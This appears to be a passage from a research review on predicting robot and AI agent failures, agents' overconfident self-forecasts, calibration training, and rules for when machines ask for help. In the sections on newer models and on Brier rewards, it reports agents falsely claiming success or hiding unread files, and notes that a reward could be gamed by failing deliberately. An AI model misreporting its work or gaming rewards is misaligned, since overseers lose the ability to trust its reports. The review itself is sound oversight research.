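Another of their tests shows that the method does more than recognise scenes. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, that started from the same state but used different movements. The method's estimate was higher for the successful movement in 86.7% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for SAFE. This is stronger evidence of forecasting than the main result, because both attempts in each pair start from the same scene.

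The same problem affects driving. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how well monitors predict when a car's planned direction will differ from an expert's by more than 10°. These differences are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed near chance. An operator already knows that turns are harder and needs a monitor that can predict which turns will go wrong.

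### A wrong perception can still end in success

A robot's vision or its predictions about people can be wrong without affecting its task. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) call a faulty prediction a component-level failure, and a system-level failure only if it makes the robot act worse. For example, a self-driving car may keep the same route even if it wrongly predicts that a parked car will turn, but it may crash if it wrongly predicts that a stranded truck will move.

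They measure the difference with regret, a term from decision theory. After the event, a program works out which action would have been best given what everyone else actually did, and how much better it would have been than the action the robot took:

regret = reward of the best action − reward of the action taken

The reward combines factors such as progress along the road and avoiding collisions, which makes it hard to compare across situations. In one simulation, a car mispredicted a stopped truck and crashed into it, for a regret of 11.4. In another, a car swerved aggressively at an intersection, for a regret of 11.7. To put such cases on the same scale, Nakamura and colleagues convert the rewards to probabilities, with better actions exponentially more likely, and subtract the probabilities instead. The crash then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. Under this formula, an action 11 points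 worse than the best one has almost no probability, so these two scores mainly reflect how clearly the best action stood out from the alternatives.

The researchers then ranked 96 simulated driving scenes by prediction error and by regret. The 20 worst scenes on each list overlapped by only 35%. One scene had a high prediction error mostly because the car kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, an error that hardly mattered. If the car asked for help whenever its predictions were wrong, many of its requests would be about errors like this.

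Regret cannot serve as a live warning because it depends on what other people did next. It could still provide better labels for a predictor that runs while the robot is working, which Nakamura and colleagues suggest as future work.

In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's three-cube task, each placement can look successful even though the tower later falls. A monitor that checks each step separately would miss this failure.

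### Warnings that come too late

Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it predicts. If nobody can act within that time, a correct warning doesn't reduce the work of supervision, though it may still help explain the failure afterwards.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how far ahead a monitor could predict failures in simulated cars. Their monitor reads the driving program's internal representations of other road users, the car's own plan and the road. It learned to predict whether the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. For one driving program, its AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that looked for inconsistent plans.

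The monitor warned of just under half of the failures. Its average lead time was 0.70 seconds counting missed failures as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. Automatic brakes may be able to use such a warning, but a driver who has been looking elsewhere would have very little time to take over.

For these results, Liang and colleagues also allowed false alarms on up to 5% of the frames with no failure ahead. At 20 frames per second, that could average one false-alarm frame every second. These frames would probably come in bursts, making fewer separate alarms, but still far too many for a person to check. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold for this comparison using the test routes themselves, so the monitor might do somewhat worse on new roads.

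With such short warnings, it makes sense for the machine to respond by itself. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the monitor's alarm triggers the brakes directly. The paper's examples include a simulated crash that the monitor predicted a few steps ahead and a crash that it missed. Automatic braking could make driving safer, but a safety driver still has to watch as long as the monitor misses crashes like the second.

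A robot that can stop safely and wait needs much less lead time. Half a second of warning may be enough for an arm holding a block, but a car in fast traffic cannot safely stop where it is. Winfield suggested that a robot slow down when its sensors detect a moving object, so that the simulator has time to finish. However, a robot that slows down too often gets less work done.

Engineers can also make a detector warn earlier by lowering its alarm threshold, but this usually causes more false alarms. For a robot that can wait, a later but more accurate warning may be better.

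## How well language-model agents forecast their own failures

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, such as searching the web or running commands on a computer. Engineers can train failure predictors for it, as they do for robots, or simply ask it how likely it is to succeed. In most tests so far, agents have overestimated their chances of success. Their estimates have also distinguished poorly between the tasks they complete and those they fail, at least until they have finished.

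### Stated percentages, token probabilities and repeated attempts

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask for a percentage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models a programming problem and asked how likely they were to solve it in one attempt. They told the models not to solve it yet and warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. This method works with any model, but the percentage is itself generated text and may not match how often the model succeeds.

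Researchers can also use token probabilities to predict failures. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity, one summary of these probabilities, is 1 if the model was certain of every token and 2 if it always chose between two equally likely ones. Low probabilities can mean that the model is unsure about the task, or only that it could have phrased the same thing in several ways. Companies often don't release these probabilities for their models, so researchers mostly use this method on models with published weights.

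A third method is to run the agent several times and compare the answers. If eight attempts all produce the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right than any one of eight different answers. But eight attempts take eight times as much computation as one, and researchers can only compare the answers once the attempts have finished, so the method gives no warning during a run.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the Judgment-in-the-Loop team) compared all three methods on research tasks. The percentage that agents stated at the last step worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Measures based on token probabilities averaged about 0.66 to 0.70, and agreement between eight attempts usually scored between the other two. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested the same three methods on tasks where agents use software tools, and found that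 methods designed for single answers were often useful for longer runs, but not consistently.

Stated confidence can be a much worse guide in small models. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with about 7 billion parameters. In three environments, the model's stated confidence predicted failure about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58, while a measure based on its token probabilities scored between 0.67 and 0.81.

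### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a problem before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Forecasts improved with capability only among the Claude models.

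Newer models are also overconfident on longer tasks. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on tasks that involve running commands on a computer. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with published weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not enough.

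Models that predict the same chance of success can also perform very differently. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An operator who uses several models would therefore need a separate threshold for each.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts at every stage of a task. They used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in real software projects. For each task, one agent did the work and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can predict the success of a copy of itself. The second agent could read the project's files but could not run code. The table gives the average forecast at each stage,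 with the AUROC in brackets.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters done | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
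| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Before starting work, Gemini forecast an average 99% chance of success, leaving little room to rank easier tasks above harder ones. For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviewing agent had more information. These small differences could be due to chance, because there were only 100 tasks.

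Still, Kaddour and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that a convincing patch (a set of code changes) can distract the reviewing agent from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecast chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

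### Doubt during the work

Forecasts made during a run could help supervisors most, because supervisors could use them to stop a failing agent before it wastes more time or does damage. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell during 71% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's during 97%. Confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so the drop doesn't show that the agents were noticing trouble. At every stage, the average forecasts for successful and failed runs were within 5 points of each other.

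Claude's average forecast of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% three-quarters of the way through. Its actual success rate was 27%, so it was fairly well calibrated for a while in between, but its predictions of which runs would fail were still close to chance. An operator who stopped runs when Claude's confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

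Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them after every step to forecast whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence in runs that would succeed, so at first they got better at ranking those runs above the ones that would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly in the failing runs, and by the later steps their ranking was worse than at the start. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

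The two teams used different models and tasks, which could explain the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues' agents also rated their own work, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents read the record of another agent's work.

Li and colleagues tested early forecasts on long research tasks, using five models with published weights: two Qwen3.5 models, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The agents made eight attempts at each of 646 questions, most of which required finding obscure facts on the web. Halfway through, no measure of confidence had an average AUROC above 0.60. After 90% of the steps, all were below 0.70. The AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.85 only at the last step.

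Suppose an operator had set an alarm to go off if the agent's confidence in success was below 90% halfway through a run. The alarm would have caught 96% of failures, but it would have gone off in roughly nine out of ten runs. Only 64% of the alarms would have been correct, little better than the 62% expected from flagging every run. At the last step, the same alarm would have caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the alarms would have been correct.

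### Agents that change direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to what they call path switching. A research agent often drops one line of search and starts another, so its confidence in the old one has little to do with the final answer.

In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to headmasters of Nobel laureates, at 60%, and then combined the two clues, at 55%. The combined search led it to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. An operator who stopped the agent when its confidence was lowest would have done so just before it found the answer.

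The researchers counted how often agents switched approach by searching their text for phrases such as "try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a set of web research questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15) up to the last switch, but five steps after it the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern held for easy, medium and hard tasks.

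This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more information, so its forecasts might have improved anyway. The finding also doesn't help an operator during a run, because nobody can tell at the time whether a switch will be the last.

The wording of the question could also have weakened the early forecasts. In the main experiment, the agents rated how likely their next search was to find useful information, not how likely their final answer was to be correct. The researchers also tried two wordings about the final answer, but only on one of the five models, and its forecasts were still weak until near the end.

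Early forecasts were better when agents ran commands on a computer. Halfway through tasks from TerminalBench, forecasts from three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. The agents also changed direction less, about twice per run on average. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a fruitless web search. But Kaddour and colleagues' agents also changed files, and their halfway forecasts were mostly near chance, so file changes can't be the whole explanation.

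For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This produced more correct answers, in a similar number of steps, than making the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dropped. It also requires no human attention during the run. But restarting only works if a failed attempt does no harm, since an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted database by starting again.

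### Rating finished work

Unless a model's confidence in its finished work is reliable, a person can't safely accept the results with high ratings and review only the rest. For the models Kaddour and colleagues tested, 72% of the ratings given to failed patches in ordinary reviews were 70% or higher, so an operator who accepted everything at or above that level would have let most of the failures through.

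Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced this share to 45%. One task was to add a field to a library's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and put the chance at 25%. Looking for bugs raised the cost of review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

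The new instruction could have helped by making the agent better at spotting faulty patches, or by lowering every rating, which improves calibration whenever an agent is overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it only lowered the ratings, by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones. Engineers could get a better result by adjusting the original ratings with a formula. Gemini's ratings fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that both models found some real faults, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance.

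For finished work, Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.85, much better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues report for ordinary reviews. Some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks. An agent that has found a web page confirming its answer has good evidence that it is right, while a patch can look correct and still fail a test the agent never sees.

But the type of task is probably not the only reason, since Li and colleagues' agents also reached between 0.79 and 0.87 on finished TerminalBench tasks. Those agents had done the work and had a record of which commands failed, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer was given only the finished patch and the project. If this difference in information is the reason, developers should ask the agent that did the work whether it succeeded, or give the reviewer the agent's full record. None of these experiments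 compared the agent with an outside reviewer on the same tasks.

Small models can judge their own finished work very poorly. On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, but only one was.

### Claims of success from newer models

Tests on more recent models have mostly measured whether agents correctly report success or failure at the end of a task, without collecting probabilities. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots by writing code, then reported whether they had completed the task. Each system made 75 attempts. OpenAI's Astra correctly reported 70% of its failures, while two systems built on Anthropic's Opus models reported 37% and 29%.

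Astra also made fewer false claims of success. It claimed success in 57 attempts and was right in 54 of them, while the Opus systems were right in 36 of 49 and 30 of 41. Some attempts ended without a claim, for example because the agent ran out of time or steps. An operator could reasonably rely on Astra's claims for tasks where an occasional failure does little harm. However, Astra failed only 20 times in this test, so the 70% figure is rough.

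Results are worse on tasks that researchers design to mislead agents. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers interfered with websites while agents were using them. Four of the six agents that read pages as text marked the task as complete in almost every run, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked only about 65% of their runs as complete, but more than half of those had failed too. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to a shop and received a forged confirmation. It ended the task without checking the order's status, which would have revealed the problem.

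An agent can also finish without doing all the work. In the tests for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. For every model, most of the reports on these runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

### Learning from failure during a session

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience of failure makes models more cautious. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, which it could accept or decline. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers told it the result of each job it accepted, and said in the instructions that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Each job had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. On average, a model that accepted every job would earn nothing, while a model that forecast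 perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

All the models kept overestimating their chances of success, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more jobs, and by the fifth offer it accepted only about half. Its earnings rose, and so did the earnings of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5.

These models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer jobs. Their ability to tell easy jobs from hard ones improved only slightly, but a model needs only a modest ability to do this to benefit from being more cautious. For example, a model that accepts only the half of the jobs it rates more highly, and solves 65% of them, earns an average of 15 cents per offer, compared with nothing if it accepts every job.

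Each model also usually accepted jobs when its stated confidence was above a certain percentage and declined them when it was below. This suggests that stated confidence reflects something that affects what the model does, and that more accurate estimates would lead to better decisions.

The jobs were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary jobs, because the researchers chose problems that either all or none of the original models had solved. The caution also came from results still in the model's context, the text available to it while it works. A new session without those results would start with the original overconfidence.

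### Rewarding honest confidence

Training could make better forecasts permanent. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in three simulated environments: household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole task would succeed. After the task, a program compared each of these estimates with the outcome and calculated a reward:

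reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The formula is called the Brier reward, after a 1950 method for scoring weather forecasts. The table shows the reward for stating different levels of confidence when the agent's true chance of success is 60%.

| Stated confidence | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Average reward |
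|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The agent earns the highest average reward by stating 60%, its true chance. If the true chance is p and the agent states c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. If the reward were 1 minus the size of the error, without squaring it, stating 60% would earn 0.52 on average and stating 100% would earn 0.60, so the agent would learn to exaggerate.

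With the Brier reward alone, an agent could earn the maximum reward of 1 by failing every task on purpose and stating a 0% chance of success. In training on live tasks, Hathidara therefore also rewarded success. If both rewards count equally, an agent that honestly states its chance of success, p, earns 1 + p² on average, so it benefits from succeeding more often. In ALFWorld, the success rate stayed at about 20%.

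Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. The WebShop figure is less certain because the test included only about 20 successes. Several other reward formulas worked about as well as the Brier reward in WebShop, but training without any reward for accurate confidence gave an AUROC of 0.56.

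Training on live tasks in ALFWorld also improved calibration. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. But much of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually fails. Only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful runs, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

### A hard task or a failing attempt

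The gains in AUROC also need to be compared with a simple baseline. Hathidara built a predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output. Its AUROC was 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld and 0.80 in WebShop, and it beat the trained model's confidence in the first two environments.

Counting steps can help predict failure because failed runs tend to last longer. If successful runs take ten steps and failed ones continue to the fiftieth, every step after the tenth belongs to a failed run, so a timer could give the same warning without any self-monitoring.

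Hathidara removed the part of the trained model's confidence that step count and output length could explain. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.63 in ALFWorld, 0.68 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, while the untrained model's confidence was near chance after the same correction. Training therefore improved the model's forecasts in a way that step count and output length do not explain.

Some of this could still be knowledge of which tasks are hard, since the length of a run may partly be a sign of difficulty. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 programming runs, in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty.

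An agent can get a high AUROC by recognizing which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail. In an invented example, an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once. It states 90% confidence in every attempt at the easy task and 10% in every attempt at the hard one. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.90, but its ratings don't distinguish the failed attempt at the easy task from the nine successes. Its AUROC would be 0.5 if it were computed only from comparisons between attempts at the same task.

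*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only information about each task, available before the agent started. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, within the range of systems that monitor the agent as it works. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict failure from the first round of a task. Such early prediction could save a lot of computing time, but the agent has done so little by then that the predictor may mostly be detecting hard tasks.

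Hathidara tested the difference directly by having the live agent attempt the same tasks several times. In ALFWorld, training raised the AUROC of first-step forecasts, made before the agent had seen the result of any action, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. But over the first three steps, training did not clearly improve its forecasts of which attempts at the same task would fail.

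In TextWorld, the trained agent got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail during the first few steps, but not over the whole run. A control experiment could not establish whether the confidence reward caused this improvement. Li and colleagues found more encouraging results for forecasts made late in a run. Among BrowseComp tasks of similar difficulty, GLM-4.7's confidence five steps after its last change of direction predicted success with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.82.

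Knowing how difficult tasks are can help an operator decide which to give an agent and which to keep for people. It helps much less with reviewing the results, because it does not show which attempts failed.

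## How a machine decides when to ask for help

Whether a machine should ask for help depends on more than its chance of failure. If a robot estimates that it has a 10% chance of dropping a box, the better choice between carrying on and calling someone depends on how much damage a drop would do and how much work the call would create.

### The asking rule

If the machine asks for help, somebody bears the cost of the request, c, whether or not the machine would have failed. In return, help prevents a loss, L, in the cases where the machine would have failed. If p is the chance of failure, help saves p × L on average, so the machine should ask when

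p × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c/L. Suppose a failed pick in a warehouse takes a worker 30 minutes to clear up and a request takes 3 minutes. The robot should then ask whenever its chance of failure is above 10%. If the worker can prevent only half of the failures, asking saves 15 minutes per failure on average, and the limit rises to 20%.

When a machine asks for help, a worker has to drop another task and spend time answering. The machine stands idle while it waits, and each false alarm may make people take the next one less seriously.

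Under this rule, self-monitoring is of little use when the possible loss is very large. If an agent might delete a database that would take 300 hours to rebuild, and a request still takes 3 minutes, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 6,000. None of the forecasts tested so far is nearly that precise, so the agent should ask every time.

The rule also needs a real probability of failure, and some numbers that engineers call confidence don't provide one. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, tested a program that chose among 729 ways of setting up an agent, such as different prompts and amounts of retrieved text. The paper used the probability that the program assigned to its chosen setup as the measure of confidence. The program gave the options nearly equal probabilities, so its confidence was about 0.14%, while the agent succeeded in about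 60% of episodes. A machine that asked for help whenever this number was low would have asked almost every time. The study was small (240 episodes with one small model), but any program that spreads its probability over hundreds of similar options would have this problem.

### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose a machine attempts 10,000 tasks and would fail at 1% of them without help. Its monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the successes. It therefore catches 90 of the 100 failures, misses the other 10, and raises 990 false alarms on the 9,900 successes. People receive 1,080 requests for help, of which only one in twelve is warranted. This hypothetical monitor is somewhat better than the Judgment-in-the-Loop detector for robots.

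Most requests for help are false alarms because successes are much more common than failures. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which is the estimated chance of failure at which the machine asks. The table shows what might happen with three thresholds.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Requests | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 2% | 268 | 30 |
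| Middle | 90% | 10% | 1,080 | 10 |
| Low | 99% | 40% | 4,059 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 812 requests and catches 20 more failures, or one for every 41 extra requests. Lowering it from middle to low adds 2,979 requests and catches nine more, or one for every 331. If a failure does as much damage as 100 requests, the middle threshold is best. If it does as much damage as 20, the high threshold is better, even though it allows three times as many silent failures as the middle one.

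The failure rate matters too. In the next table, the monitor always catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of successes.

| Tasks that would fail | Requests | Warranted requests | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,008 | 9 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 90 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 100 |

When a machine's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% but its monitor stays the same, the machine asks for help almost as often as before, and more than 99% of its requests are false alarms. For the improvement to reduce supervision, engineers have to recalibrate the monitor so that its estimates of risk fall along with the failure rate and fewer tasks pass the threshold for asking.

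### Setting a threshold from past cases

Engineers often don't know the costs of failures and requests well enough to use the asking rule directly. They can instead choose an error rate that they are willing to accept. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below this rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model, and called their system KnowNo. It works in four steps:

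1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and a program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows a person the options that are left, and the person chooses.

For example, suppose somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

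To set the threshold, engineers collect past cases, label the correct option in each, and record the probability the model gave it. Suppose they have 19 cases and accept errors in 15% of new cases. They add one to the number of past cases and multiply by 0.85, which gives 17. They then sort the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 17th as the threshold. If the threshold is 28%, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 28%.

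This works because a new case, if it comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th when all 20 are ranked together. The correct option misses the threshold only if the new case ranks 18th, 19th or 20th, a chance of 3 in 20, or 15%.

The argument depends only on the ranks, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, it asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and chose a correct plan about equally often with both.

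### What KnowNo saved

Ren and colleagues reported that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than other rules for asking. One of these, a simpler rule, adds the probabilities of the most likely options until the total reaches a set level. When a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and the simpler rule at 72%, with about the same success rate. The comparison therefore shows a saving over a robot that asks more often, not over having a person watch the robot.

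KnowNo still asked for a lot of help. In the sorting test, which had a target of 75% task completion, the robot completed 74% of its 50 trials but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. Without help, the same planner succeeded in 38% of trials and failed in 62%. If the trials were equally hard, the robot asked for help in at least 30% of trials (92 minus 62) that it would have completed alone.

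The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the plan, and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen test, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. The experiments assumed that the answers were correct.

An error rate of 15% is an average, which can hide large differences between tasks. If 80% of a robot's tasks are easy, it can reach 85% overall by succeeding at 95% of the easy tasks and only 45% of the hard ones. The method also treats all errors alike, so putting the wrong cup on a shelf counts the same as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. It keeps the average number of options on the list small, but this doesn't necessarily keep interruptions rare. Ren and colleagues suggested that future work could minimise the number of requests directly.

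### When new cases do not resemble the old ones

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it no longer applies when a robot moves from an office kitchen to a hospital. In the 10,000-task example, a threshold that allows 10 silent failures when 1% of tasks would fail would allow 100 if a new setting raised that share to 10%.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the assumption is less plausible when a task has several steps, because each action changes what the machine faces next. Ren and colleagues handled this by treating a whole task as one case. For each past task, they recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step, and used these values to set the threshold. This allows the steps within a task to depend on each other, but new tasks still have to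 resemble the old ones.

Someone also has to label the past cases. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label 400 cases with one step each, and about 4 hours for 400 with several steps. That is little work if thousands of later tasks resemble them, but engineers have to repeat the labeling whenever the robot's surroundings or its software change substantially.

### Asking a question or asking for hands

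KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped this assumption. Their robot generates ten possible sequences of movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words, and a second model judges which match the instruction, with "none of the above" as one of its options.

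A conformal threshold again determines which options stay on the list. If only one sequence remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer it and then learns from the correction.

This matters for supervision because answering a question takes a few seconds, while steering a robot arm takes a person's full attention. The researchers measured the share of steps at which a person intervened, and compared their method with two others. In one, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they think it necessary. In the other, the robot asks for help when several versions of its control model disagree about how to move.

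| Task | Conformal method | Person watches | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

For the block, the conformal method needed only about one percentage point less intervention than the method with a watching person, but it probably saves much more work than that, because the figures leave out the time the person spends watching all the other steps. On the other hand, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, however long the person took to answer. An interruption would be a greater burden than that for someone busy in another room.

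The method still depends heavily on how engineers obtain the probabilities. When the researchers had the judging model reason step by step first, it rated almost everything as ambiguous, and the robot asked a question in nearly 100% of cases. The model did better when asked to list what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning was. Engineers also have to recalibrate the threshold each time the robot learns from corrections, because the learning changes how it moves.

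Almost any method can succeed more often by asking for help more often, so a fair comparison has to account for the number of requests. *LBAP* (2024) does this by plotting success against the share of cases with human help at many thresholds. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compares methods for robots that ask a person to confirm which object an instruction refers to. Its two conformal rules were more accurate than KnowNo at every number of questions, although the researchers simulated the person's answers.

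### Handing over to a stronger agent

A machine can also get help from another machine. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model operates a computer, and Claude Opus 5, a much stronger and more expensive model, handles difficult tasks. The researchers first recorded the small model's internal activity on 99 tasks, some completed and some failed. On a new task, a program scores how much closer the activity is to the past failures than to the past successes. It does this once before the work starts and again after every action. If the score passes a threshold, Opus takes over for the rest of the task.

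The small model then keeps running as an observer. At every third step, it works out what it would do next, and the program scores the small model's internal activity again. If the score is high, the program discards the action Opus was about to take and prompts Opus to reconsider with more effort.

Wang and colleagues tested four small models on 262 tasks. The models completed 37% to 52% of the tasks alone. With LEASH, they handed over 43% to 64% of the tasks, and success rates rose to 66% to 74%. The best combination completed 73.7% of tasks at an average cost of $0.41, while Opus alone completed 72.9% at $0.51.

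Handing over the same share of tasks at random gave success rates 6.6 to 11.9 points lower than the full system did. For the best combination, the full system's advantage fell from 11.9 to 6.2 points when the researchers switched off the observer. So roughly half of that advantage seems to come from monitoring Opus after the handover, rather than from choosing the right tasks to hand over.

The signal that triggers handovers during the work is weak. Wang and colleagues report its accuracy for two small models, where it predicted failure at parts of a task with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.58. Such a poor forecast can still be useful under the asking rule because the system can afford many unnecessary handovers to Opus, which cost a few tens of cents each at most. If the helper were a person, the best combination would have sent that person 168 requests in 262 tasks, many of them probably unnecessary.

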